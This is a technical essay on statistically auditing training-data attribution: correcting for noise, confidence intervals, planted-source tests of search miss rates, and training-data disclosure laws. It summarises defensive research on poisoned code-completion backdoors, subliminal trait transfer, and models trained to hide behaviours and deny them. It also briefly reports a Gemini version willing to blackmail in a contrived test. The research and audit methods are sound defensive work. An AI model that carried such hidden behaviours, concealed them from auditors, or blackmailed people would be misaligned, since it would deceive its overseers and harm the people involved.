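Correcting for noise takes far fewer retrainings than averaging it away. The usual practice is to average five runs per subset, and Vary and colleagues reproduced the five-run score just as accurately with two to five times fewer retrainings. On CIFAR-10, the correction with two runs also removed much of the bias that remained after averaging 20 runs. Their error bounds suggest that the advantage grows with the number of runs, because halving the error takes about four times as many runs with the correction and eight times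 as many with plain averaging.

Rank correlations are also slightly too low when there are few subsets. Correcting this bias made estimates from 32 subsets as accurate as those from 96 on CIFAR-10. With a true correlation near 0.5, the bias is about 0.09 for four subsets but less than 0.005 for 100, so it hardly matters in the invented audit.

Randomness in the attribution method lowers the correlation in the same way, and averaging the scores from several attribution runs reduces this randomness. Vary and colleagues could predict the LDS of a large average from as few as two runs, usually to within 0.01. An auditor can use this prediction to decide how many runs to do. However, the auditor shouldn't report the predicted LDS without carrying out those runs, because the findings are based on the attribution scores the auditor used.

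### When the formula doesn't match the training

Once the auditor has corrected for noise, much of the remaining error may come from the attribution formula. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, examined methods that follow a model's training step by step and estimate how a small change at one step would carry through to the end. They sort the errors into three levels:

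- Configuration-level errors occur when the formula assumes a different training procedure from the one the developer used.
- Algorithm-level errors come from approximations that make the calculation affordable, mainly the assumption that small changes have proportional effects.
- System-level errors come from rounding and from hardware that doesn't repeat calculations exactly. They affect real retraining too, and were relatively small.

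The most important configuration-level error was assuming the wrong optimiser, the rule that turns each batch of data into a change in the model's weights. Developers train most modern models with AdamW, but existing methods assumed a simpler rule, stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW, then compared it and the SGD version with the actual effect of leaving an example out of one training step.

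For GPT-2 at a medium learning rate, the correlation between estimated and actual influence was 0.43 with the SGD formula and 0.83 with the AdamW formula. Subtracting the squared correlations from 1 gives an unattributed share of the variation in ranks: 81% with the SGD formula and 32% with the AdamW formula, for the same model and data. Training noise can't explain the difference, because everything except the omitted example stayed the same.

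Algorithm-level error grew with the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and with the number of steps remaining. For the largest model, Llama 3.2-1B, the correlation fell from 0.67 at the lowest learning rate to 0.28 at the highest, even with the right optimiser. An example from early in a long training run is therefore harder to score than one from near the end.

An auditor can avoid many configuration-level errors by asking the developer for the optimiser settings, learning-rate schedule and batch order. Deng and colleagues offer an estimate of the approximation error that needs only the original training run. Its rank correlation with the actual size of the error was between 0.83 and 0.89, though they checked this only on small image classifiers. The estimate shows which scores are least reliable but not whether they are too high or too low, so the auditor can't use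 it to correct the unattributed share.

### An interval for the 75%

The 75% came from a correlation of 0.5 between predicted and actual recommendation rates. Suppose the auditor used 100 random halves of the data and trained one model on each. Sample correlations have a lopsided distribution, so the usual approach is Fisher's transformation, which makes it roughly normal:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

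For *r* = 0.5 and *n* = 100, *z* is 0.549 and its standard error is 0.102. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives correlations from 0.34 to 0.63. The 95% confidence interval around the unattributed share of 75% therefore runs from 60% to 89%.

This interval does not correct for attenuation. If λ is 0.5, the squared correlation without noise is 1.5 times the observed one, or 0.375. The unattributed share then falls from 75% to about 63%, and the difference of about 12 percentage points is training noise. Multiplying the squared endpoints by 1.5 gives an interval from 40% to 83%.

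The corrected interval is still too narrow because it treats λ as known. The auditor can't estimate λ from a single run per subset and would have to train extra models. If the auditor trained a second model on each of 20 subsets and estimated λ at 0.5, true values from about 0.2 to 2.3 would be plausible. The estimated share would be 69% at the low end of that range and 18% at the high end, before allowing for error in the correlation.

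More training runs help, but the effect depends on how the auditor divides them. The table compares the original 100 runs with three ways of dividing 400. It assumes that λ is 0.5 and that the underlying correlation is the same in each case.

| Design | Uncorrected share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 subsets, 1 run each | 75% (60% to 89%) | 63% (40% to 83%) |
| 400 subsets, 1 run each | 75% (67% to 82%) | 63% (51% to 73%) |
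| 200 subsets, 2 runs each | 70% (59% to 80%) | 63% (49% to 76%) |
| 100 subsets, 4 runs each | 67% (52% to 82%) | 63% (46% to 79%) |

Using four times as many subsets roughly halves the width of the interval. Without the correction, though, the estimate remains biased, and the larger experiment's interval of 67% to 82% excludes the true value of 63%.

The best choice is probably 200 subsets with two runs each. Its corrected interval is only slightly wider than the one from 400 subsets, and the repeated runs can be used to estimate λ. Sampling error in λ would then make the estimated share vary only from about 60% to 64%.

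Fisher's formula is for ordinary correlations. An auditor who has a rank correlation, such as the LDS, can first convert it to an ordinary one, assuming predictions and outputs are jointly normal. A rank correlation of 0.48 then corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.5. Vary and colleagues checked the conversion in 220 settings and found average discrepancies below 0.006.

### An interval for the 21%

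The headline figure needs its own calculation, because it is a ratio of two average rates, 6% without A and B and 28% with all the listed data. Suppose each average comes from five models, and that the rates of models trained on the same data have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Each average then has a standard error *s* of 2/√5, or 0.9 points. The standard error of the share is approximately

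$$\mathrm{SE}(U) \approx U\sqrt{\left(\frac{s}{m_{\text{without}}}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{s}{m_{\text{all}}}\right)^2}$$

The standard error is 3.3 percentage points. With only ten models in total, the auditor should multiply it by 2.3 instead of 1.96 to allow for uncertainty in the standard deviation. This gives an interval from 14% to 29%. With 20 models for each version of the data, the interval would run from 18% to 25%.

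Nearly all of the uncertainty in the share comes from the 6% rate. A one-point error in that rate changes the share by 3.6 percentage points, while a one-point error in the 28% rate changes it by less than one. An auditor with money for a few more runs should therefore spend most of the money on models trained without the suspect data.

### Resampling runs instead of prompts

Auditors have far more test prompts than training runs, but the answers to those prompts are not independent observations. Five models answering 1,000 questions each give 5,000 answers. Treating them as independent would give an interval of 19% to 24% for the 21%, about a third as wide as the interval calculated from the runs.

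The answers aren't independent because they all share the noise of the training run that produced the model. If the order of the training data happens to make one model favor the supplier unusually strongly, hundreds of its answers may shift together. Another 10,000 prompts would measure that model's bias more precisely but wouldn't show how biased a model from another run would be.

The same applies to the LDS when a tester averages it over many prompts. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) reports 95% intervals from a bootstrap that resamples the data subsets. Vary and colleagues used a jackknife for one of their comparisons. They divided the subsets into 20 groups and recalculated the result with each group left out in turn.

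With 200 subsets and two runs each, the auditor would draw 200 subsets at random, allowing repeats and keeping both runs of each subset together. The auditor would then recalculate the correlation, λ and the corrected share, repeat this several thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the corrected shares as the confidence interval. Because λ is recalculated for each draw, the interval includes the uncertainty in λ that the simpler calculation ignored.

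The method assumes that runs on different subsets are independent, so the auditor should use new seeds for each subset. If the report's claim covers purchasing questions in general, not only the 1,000 in the test, the auditor should resample the questions as well as the runs.

### Influence as a hypothesis test

Some clients only want to know whether a dataset had a detectable effect. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, define influence by how easily someone could tell models trained with a dataset from models trained without it. A tester who looks at a model's output can make two mistakes. A type I error is to conclude that the dataset was missing when the model had trained on it, and a type II error is to miss its absence. If α and β are the rates of the two errors, the influence is

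$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. When the outputs are normally distributed with equal spread, μ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations.

In the invented audit, removing set A lowers the rate by 10 points, which is a μ of 5 if the standard deviation is 2 points throughout. Removing set B lowers it by 2 points, a μ of 1. At a type I error rate of 5%, a tester would detect B's absence from a single model only about 26% of the time. Five runs of each kind aren't enough either, since the 95% interval for B's effect is about −1 to 5 points, which includes zero. But after A is removed, B's μ rises to 6, so the auditor should test B both with and without A in the data.

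Measuring μ directly could take hundreds of retrained models, so Panda and colleagues estimate it from the many steps of a single training run. At regular points, they calculate how closely the gradient from a batch of training data aligns with the gradient from a test example, once with the suspect data in the batch and once without. The algorithm then looks for the threshold that best separates the two sets of values. By a result similar to the central limit theorem, the combined influence approaches the normal form when training consists of many small, similar steps.

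A test of f-INE added 50 biased instructions about Joe Biden and another 50 about abortion to the fine-tuning data of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. f-INE ranked more than 60% of the biased Biden instructions among the most influential 20% of examples, compared with 44% for LESS, a method that averages the alignments. f-INE's scores also varied 64% less than LESS's across three training runs.

f-INE looks useful for finding suspects, but μ can't be turned into an unattributed share. It measures how detectable an effect is, in standard deviations, and the values for different datasets don't add up to a total. Steps within one run also aren't independent, although the researchers take measures to reduce the problem. And because the algorithm keeps the largest value over all thresholds, it probably overstates weak influences.

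### How data change the spread of results

Data can also affect how much models differ from one another. For example, a dataset might cause half of all training runs to produce a model that recommends the supplier on 48% of questions, and the other half to produce one that does so on 8%, for an average of 28%. If every run without the dataset also gave 28%, comparing the averages would show no influence.

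Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose predicting the whole distribution of results over training runs. They compare the distributions with and without an example by the change in average, the change in variance, and the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the results in one distribution would have to move to match the other. In a small curve-fitting task, removing the example that most affected the distribution changed the average only modestly but made the models' predictions much more uncertain. A different example had the largest effect on the average.

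One method avoids retraining by taking several models trained on the full data and estimating how each would shift if a given training example were absent. It treats the shifted models as a sample from the distribution of models trained without that example. On a small regression task, this sample was closer to the results of actual retraining than the original models were.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also offer a more charitable explanation for the instability that Karthikeyan and Søgaard found. Removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution too little to detect in a few runs. On this view, leave-one-out retraining is noisy but not invalid, and a low correlation with it doesn't prove that an attribution method has failed. They note that the LDS tests only predictions of the average, and suggest similar scores for other features of the distribution.

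The invented audit should therefore report the spread. The average rate without A and B is 6%, with a confidence interval of about 4% to 8%. But the client will deploy one model, and a single new model trained without A and B could plausibly recommend the supplier on 1% to 11% of questions.

### Models too large to retrain

None of these calculations is possible if the auditor can't afford to retrain the model even once. The auditor then has to test something smaller, such as a scaled-down model or a short stretch of training.

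*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) presents evidence that training data influence small and large models in consistent ways. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) found that a stand-in model with a similar architecture remained useful even when its size differed from the target's and the target's design wasn't known in detail. An auditor could retrain a small model many times on versions of the listed data and calculate an interval as above. That interval would describe the small model, without accounting for differences between it and the target model. Those differences might be large for behaviours that appear only at scale.

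Tests on short stretches of training have had good results. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters to do arithmetic and scored the training data with Ilyas and Engstrom's method. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the calculation produced numbers too large for the computer to store, and 44.7% of the scores were unusable. After the researchers limited the size of the numbers, the LDS was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. The LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99 on four 100-step stretches of the larger model's training.

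Each full-run score came from only 12 subsets. Fisher's transformation gives an interval from about minus 0.4 to 0.7 for the score of 0.22, so the method might be useless or moderately good over a full run. An auditor with similar results should report the interval rather than say that the method works or fails.

Lee and colleagues also found that rankings of individual blocks of text didn't carry over to runs with other seeds, batch sizes or optimisers (correlations were at most 0.09), but patterns for whole families of data did. When they removed worked examples from the training data and continued training from a checkpoint, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. An auditor of a large model can therefore be more confident in claims about datasets than in claims about documents. However, continuing training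 from a checkpoint can't measure what the suspect data contributed before that checkpoint.

If only the finished model is available, the auditor can train it a little further. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) does this with reduced learning rates and repeats it with 100 seeds to average out the effect of data order. The result measures how sensitive the finished model is to particular examples, not how the model would have turned out without them.

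In all these cases, the auditor can report an interval for what was tested, name the smaller model or the stretch of training it applies to, and state that there is no interval for the full model. Applying that interval to the deployed model would imply a precision nobody has measured.

### Errors outside the interval

Some errors are the same in every retraining run. If the auditor retrains with the wrong learning rate or an incomplete copy of the fine-tuning data, all the results may shift together, and more runs will only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Comparing the retrained models with the deployed one partly checks for this. In the invented audit, the deployed model's rate of 30% is one standard deviation above the retrained average of 28%, which is unremarkable. A much larger gap would suggest that the auditor hadn't reproduced the original training.

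The way the auditor selects datasets can also bias the result. Suppose the auditor tests 50 datasets with a few runs each and keeps the ones with the largest drops. Some of those drops will be large partly by chance, so estimates from the same runs will overstate the datasets' effect and make the unattributed share too small. The auditor should choose the datasets first and then estimate the share from new runs. The interval also leaves out any uncertainty in the denominator or base rate.

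The interval also doesn't account for missing sources. The range from 14% to 29% would be just as wide whether the remaining six points were ordinary recommendations or came from a hidden source in the starting checkpoint.

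## Testing whether the search would have found a hidden source

In the invented audit, models retrained without the reviews and forum posts still recommend the supplier on 6% of questions. Suppose the auditor searches the rest of the listed data for anything else that favours the supplier and finds nothing. Either the data contains no such source or the search missed it. To judge which is more likely, the auditor needs the search's miss rate, the fraction of hidden sources that it fails to find.

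Auditors can plant data with a known effect, train a model on it, run the audit's search, and count how often the search misses the planted data. This gives them a miss rate, which they can't measure on sources they don't know about. The f-INE test with biased instructions about Joe Biden and abortion was a small experiment of this kind.

### Planting the sources

Someone who takes no part in the search should create the planted sources. In the invented audit, each source might be a batch of documents that favour the supplier. The person who created the batch adds it to a copy of the training data and trains a new model on that copy, so the deployed model doesn't change.

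The number of planted documents is a poor guide to their effect. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, found that some examples they had labelled as misaligned changed a model's behaviour more than others with the same label. Whoever plants the documents should therefore measure each batch's effect by training models with and without it. In the invented audit, results from models trained on identical data have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so five runs with the batch and five without give the effect to within about 3 points. Getting within 1 point takes about 31 runs of each.

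The planter should also leave A and B out of the data, because a batch that repeats their message might otherwise add very little. The effects should vary in size, and some should be about six points, because a single hidden source could account for everything that remains.

The planter then decides which documents the searchers receive. Including the planted batch tests whether the searchers can recognise a source in the listed data, while withholding it tests whether they can tell from the model that something is missing. Searchers who rely on attribution scores alone will miss every withheld source. The auditor should report the miss rates for the two tests separately.

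The searchers shouldn't know how many sources there are, how large their effects are, or which models contain them. Some models should contain none, so that the searchers can't assume there is something to find and the auditor can count false alarms. The searchers should have the same tools and time as in the real search, and whoever plants the sources should write down in advance what counts as a find. For example, naming the right batch might count, while flagging one odd document from it might not.

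### Counting the misses

Even if the searchers find all 60 planted sources, the true miss rate could be above zero. A search that misses 2% of sources would find all 60 about 30% of the time.

If the true miss rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of no misses in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

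$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no misses in 60 trials, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 4.9%. A single miss would raise it to 7.7%. The rule of three approximates the bound for *n* trials with no misses as 3/*n*. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for a small miss rate *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*.

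Each planted source counts as one trial, however many documents it contains. If the planter adds 60 similar reviews to one model's training data, a searcher who recognises the first will probably recognise the rest, so they count as one trial. Running 60 trials requires at least 60 trained models, unless the planter puts several unrelated sources into each.

The 4.9% also applies only to the mixture of sources in the test. Small effects are harder to find than large ones, so the auditor should count the misses at each size. Suppose the 60 sources in the invented audit came in three sizes, with these results:

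| Effect of the planted source | Planted | Missed | Miss rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 20 | 12 | 60% | 78% |
| 6 points | 20 | 2 | 10% | 28% |
| 12 points | 20 | 0 | 0% | 14% |

The overall miss rate of 14 in 60, or 23%, is not close to the rate at any of the three effect sizes. The auditor should instead report the smallest effect that the search finds reliably, and define "reliably" before the test. If it means finding at least 90% of the planted sources, the smallest such effect is six points. If it means being 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 10%, even the 12-point effect doesn't qualify, because 20 trials are too few. The auditor would need at least 29 trials at that size without a miss.

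### From a miss rate to a probability

How likely a hidden source is after a clean search depends partly on how likely it was before. Let π be that prior probability, *m* the miss rate, and *f* the rate of false alarms when there is no hidden source. Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{hidden source} \mid \text{clean search}) = \frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

In 1,000 audits like the invented one, with a prior probability of 20% and no false alarms, 200 would have a hidden source. A search that finds 90% of such sources would miss 20 and would also come back clean in the 800 audits without one, so 20 of the 820 clean searches, or 2.4%, would have missed a source. A search that finds only 40% would miss 120, which is 13% of its 920 clean searches.

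These are the detection rates for the six-point and two-point sources in the table. A clean search is therefore fairly good evidence against another six-point source, but it barely changes the odds of a two-point source. Even the 2.4% is uncertain, because the miss rate used to calculate it comes from 20 trials. If the miss rate were at its upper bound of 28%, the probability would be 6.6%.

The prior is a judgement about the client's record-keeping and motives, and planted-source tests can't supply it. With a prior of 50%, the probability of a hidden source after the same two searches would be 9% and 38%. The auditor should show the result for several priors and let readers choose. False alarms matter less, since a false-alarm rate of 10% in audits without a hidden source would only raise the 2.4% to 2.7%.

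Repeating a weak search may not help much. If a second search also missed 60% of sources, independently of the first, finding nothing again would lower the probability of a hidden source from 13% to 8%. But a second search with the same tools will tend to miss the same sources, so the probability would stay close to 13%.

### Planted data that resembles the behaviour

Some of the lowest miss rates come from tests in which the planted data look like the behaviour they cause. An attacker can poison the fine-tuning data of a code-completion model so that the model writes insecure code when a particular cue appears. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a system that starts from one insecure completion and looks for the fine-tuning examples that caused it.

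For each attack, the researchers mixed 20 poisoned examples (140 for one attack) with 80,000 ordinary Python files and fine-tuned a model on them. In the search, a language model first summarises what makes the completion unsafe. A second program then retrieves the training files with the most similar code, and the language model judges whether each file does the same unsafe thing.

Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* reports that CodeTracer's false negative rate stayed below 0.03. Removing the files it traced brought the attacks' success rate close to zero, and CodeTracer remained accurate when the number of harmless files rose to eight million. Two attacks designed to evade it raised the false negative rate to only a few percent.

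That rate is the fraction of poisoned examples that CodeTracer missed, but an auditor wants to know how many sources it would miss. Gao and colleagues tested eight standard attacks with three kinds of unsafe code, for 24 planted sources. A false negative rate this low suggests that CodeTracer found at least part of every source, but no misses in 24 trials is still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 12%. That bound is optimistic because the sources share three kinds of unsafe code and aren't really independent.

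The false alarm rate is harder to judge. Help Net Security points out that the three unsafe patterns are common in ordinary code, so a low rate is informative only if the harmless files included enough of them. Gao and colleagues also assume that the model was clean before fine-tuning, so their search would not cover a source in the starting checkpoint.

Kowal and colleagues propose Concept Influence, a method for tracing broader behaviours to training data. Ordinary influence functions often pick out text that merely shares words with the answer under study. Concept Influence replaces the answer with a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a concept, such as "evil", and scores each training example by how much the example pushes the model in that direction.

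The researchers tested Concept Influence on four datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and flawed solutions to maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples, removed the highest-scoring ones, retrained the model, and had a language model rate how evil its answers were. Removing these examples substantially lowered the rating on every dataset, and Concept Influence did better than standard influence functions. A much simpler version, which only measures how strongly each example activates the concept, was 20 times faster and often did about as well as influence functions.

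This is good evidence that the method can rank suspect data, but little evidence that it can find a well-hidden source. Half of the examples in this test were bad, compared with about one in 4,000 in the CodeTracer experiment. The user also has to define the concept beforehand, which is easy in the invented audit because the auditor knows that the model favours one supplier. It would be impossible if nobody had noticed the behaviour.

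### Models with hidden behaviours

When nobody has noticed the behaviour, the auditor has to find it before tracing it to any data. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often an AI agent can find a hidden behaviour. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then used one of two kinds of further training to teach each model not to admit its behaviour.

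The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could talk to the target model, sometimes with an extra tool, but had no access to the training data. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right. They ran the agent 16 times on each target with each of 13 sets of tools.

With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. If an auditor's search detects hidden behaviours at these rates and finds none, a 20% prior probability that the model has one would fall to 14% with conversation alone and to 10% with the best tool.

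The same agent would probably do worse in a real search, because in this experiment it knew that every model had something to find. It also made ten guesses each time, so the experiment can't show how often it would raise a false alarm on a normal model. But an auditor might find more by using one of the much stronger models than Haiku 4.5 that are now available.

The results varied widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. With conversation alone, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to agree with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. When it could read transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the tendency to agree in 41. On one group of models, it found opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by conversation and in 15 of 16 with some of the other tools. An auditor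 with a limited budget should therefore probably try a different tool rather than do more runs with the same one.

The miss rate can be high even when auditors have access to the training data. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), agents received the fine-tuning dataset and the model before and after training, and had to decide whether a customer's fine-tuning job had a harmful purpose. They caught about 50% of the harmful jobs and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. If a job had a 20% prior probability of being harmful, a clean result from such an agent would lower that probability to about 11%.

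### Traits passed on through unrelated data

CodeTracer works because the poisoned examples contain the same unsafe logic as the completion. In subliminal learning, however, a model picks up a trait from data that have no apparent connection to it. In the usual experiment, as Anthropic describes it, researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and have it generate something unrelated, such as lists of numbers. They remove any explicit reference to the trait and use the rest to train a "student" that starts from the same initial model as the teacher. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students of an owl-loving teacher chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than a baseline model.

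Searchers who read the data would find only lists of numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that even if they traced the behaviour to the right lists, it would be unclear how the two are related. They might well dismiss the result as a false alarm unless they retrained the model without those lists.

Attribution methods that use gradients look promising here because they don't depend on what a document means. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested three of these methods in September on three small language models, with three favourite animals for each model. They used each method to rank the number lists by influence, divided the ranking into ten equal groups, and trained a new student on each group. If the ranking is good, students trained on the top group should name the animal far more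 often than those trained on the bottom group. They divided this difference by the effect of training on the full dataset, so a score of 0 means the ranking is useless and 1 means the difference is as large as the full effect.

The best method was EK-FAC, an approximation to influence functions. When it ranked individual tokens, the small units of text a language model reads, it scored between 0.25 and 1.30 in every setting. It was much less reliable when it ranked whole lists, working reasonably well on Qwen, poorly on Llama, and close to uselessly on OLMo except when the animal was a dog. For three of the nine model-animal combinations, its score on whole lists was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers found no consistent explanation for the differences and concluded that an auditor can't rely on ranking whole samples without checking it in each setting.

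If those three combinations count as misses, the miss rate is 33%, but with only nine trials the true rate could be as high as 66%. The task was also easier than an audit in one respect, because every list came from a teacher with the trait. The methods only had to find the most influential parts of a dataset already under suspicion.

Weckbecker and colleagues had to tell each method which animal to look for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, removed that requirement in October with a method called STIFLE. It needs several datasets on different tasks, all from the same teacher. The user trains a separate copy of the base model on each dataset and records how its weights change. The datasets teach different skills by different amounts, but the teacher's trait should leave roughly the same mark every time. STIFLE looks for the most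 consistent direction of change:

$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

Here Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and *S* describes how much the changes vary between datasets. Multiplying by the inverse of *S* in effect divides the average change in each direction by the variance in that direction. A useful skill with an average change of 5 and a variance of 4 would score 1.25, while a trait with an average change of 1 and a variance of 0.01 would score 100.

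To find out what the direction represents, the user steers the model strongly along it and reads the answers. In the experiments, models began to mention the trait animal in reply to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. Smaller adjustments along the same direction removed the preference without harming performance on the tasks. Egan and colleagues used ten tasks but only one base model, and every trait was an animal preference.

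The researchers describe STIFLE as a screening procedure because it always returns a direction, even when there is no trait. It can also miss a trait that some datasets transmit much more strongly than others. They consider this mostly harmless, because a student wouldn't reliably inherit such a trait. That seems too optimistic for an audit. A model that favours one supplier only when someone asks about purchasing may show no sign of that preference on most tasks, and the researchers leave such conditional traits to future work. Even when STIFLE identifies a trait, it doesn't identify the training examples that carried it.

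In the newest study, *GhostBusters* (26 November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda use data from Phantom Transfer, an earlier experiment that produced both poisoned and clean sets of a teacher's answers. Their method, GradDiff, identified the poisoned trait without needing it specified in advance. They observe that asking a language model to read the documents can work well when the behaviour is obvious from the text, but that attribution is much harder when the signal is faint and spread over the whole dataset. They chose Phantom Transfer as a controlled substitute for the traits that models inherit in ordinary development, so their success is only indirect evidence about those traits.

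### Sources unlike the planted ones

The main weakness of this approach is that a miss rate holds only for sources like the planted ones. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, the best tool found the hidden behaviour in 86.6% of runs when models had learned it from documents and had the weaker training against confessing it. When models had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training, the average success rate over all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than about two points. An auditor who had planted only the first kind of source would have reported a miss rate of 13% for a search that misses most of the second kind. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that benchmarks with only one kind of training can create false confidence.

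Planted sources may also be easier to find than natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that training a model on a narrow subject changes its internal activity in ways that simple tools can detect. Planted data are usually narrow, but a preference absorbed from thousands of scattered web pages might leave no such trace.

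Disguised data are harder still. Gisler and colleagues trained models on text that had passed strict automatic content checks, and the text still raised a preference by up to 19 percentage points. The effect was strong for two of the five traits they tried, weak for two others, and not statistically significant for the last. Someone who planted data for only one trait could have concluded, depending on the trait, that such data are dangerous or that they do nothing.

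Real cases could make the tests less artificial. Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* notes that existing benchmarks rely on deliberately poisoned data, and instead studies a harmful behaviour that emerged by itself while developers trained the OLMo 2 models on preferred and rejected answers. To test each attribution method, the researchers removed or relabelled the 30,000 examples it ranked highest and repeated that stage of training. Once retraining had confirmed the causes of a collection of such cases, an auditor could give them to searchers and count how many they solve. The case of OpenAI's goblins could be included if the company retrained the model without the suspect reward.

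Few cases have been solved so far. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) examines three unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about dates and a willingness to blackmail people in a contrived test. The researchers traced these two traits largely to the model that had generated the fine-tuning data. Removing examples that showed undesirable behaviour often worked surprisingly poorly.

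An auditor should therefore plant several kinds of source and report the miss rate for each. If someone may have hidden a source on purpose, the highest miss rate is the relevant one, because a person who knows how auditors search will choose a source they tend to miss. Suppose the 20% prior in the invented audit is split evenly between an ordinary hidden source and a disguised one, and the search finds 90% of ordinary sources but no disguised ones. A clean search then lowers the total probability only from 20% to 12%, nearly all of it for the disguised source.

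More searching of the same kind won't reduce that 12% by much. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where the data came from and testing the model that generated it for unwanted traits. Neither check depends on recognising anything in the data.

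## Checking that the list of training data is complete

An auditor usually gets the list of training data from the client. Neither attribution nor a search of the listed data can find a dataset that the client left out, so the auditor needs separate evidence that the list is complete, especially when the client wants to publish an exclusion claim. This evidence ranges in strength from the client's word, the weakest, to a cryptographic record that the developer keeps during training, the strongest.

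### The developer's statement

Signing a statement that the list is complete takes almost no effort. The statement can be false without anyone lying, because the person who signs it may not know what a colleague added two years earlier. A specific statement is more useful than a general one. If the client signs a list of files with a hash of each (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does), the client can't quietly alter the list later, and one training document missing from it is enough to prove the statement wrong.

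The auditor can also compare the list with the training logs. Suppose the logs show 20,000 training steps of 500,000 tokens each, or 10 billion tokens in all. If the listed data come to 9.4 billion tokens, counting repeats, 600 million tokens have no listed source. A matching total is weaker evidence, because the client could have swapped one dataset for another of the same size or edited the logs.

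### Public summaries

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage from pre-training to fine-tuning, but the detail it requires depends on the kind of source:

- **Scraped websites:** The provider names the top 10% of internet domains, ranked by how much content it scraped from each. Small and medium-sized companies name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
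- **Public datasets:** The provider names any dataset that makes up more than 3% of its public data of one type, such as text or images, and describes the others in general terms.
- **Licensed data:** The provider states whether it has licensing agreements with rightsholders and which types of data they cover.
- **Other private datasets:** The provider names the main ones that are already publicly known and describes the rest.
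- **User data:** The provider states whether it trained on users' data and which of its products collected them.

A summary can follow these rules and still leave out many sources. A large company that scraped a million domains could leave 900,000 of them unnamed. A company that took its public text from 40 datasets of equal size wouldn't have to name any, because each would make up only 2.5% of the total. In the invented audit, a small forum that praised the supplier would probably fall below the cut-off.

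Providers that break the rules risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office checks only whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, not whether particular works went into the training. For an auditor, a summary is therefore still an unverified statement by the developer, despite the risk of a fine.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data in twelve categories, including how they acquired it and whether any of it is copyrighted or synthetic. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) calls early compliance broad and vague. OpenAI's disclosure lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. That description would fit many large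 language models. xAI challenged the law, lost in a federal court in March 2026, and is appealing.

Compliance in Europe started slowly. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively and found five training data summaries published by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major provider. They graded the five with a framework of 242 measures. They reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that four passed and the summary for Microsoft's Phi model failed. The summary for Apertus, an open model from Swiss AI, got top marks throughout. But a grader who hasn't seen the training data can't tell whether a summary leaves out a dataset.

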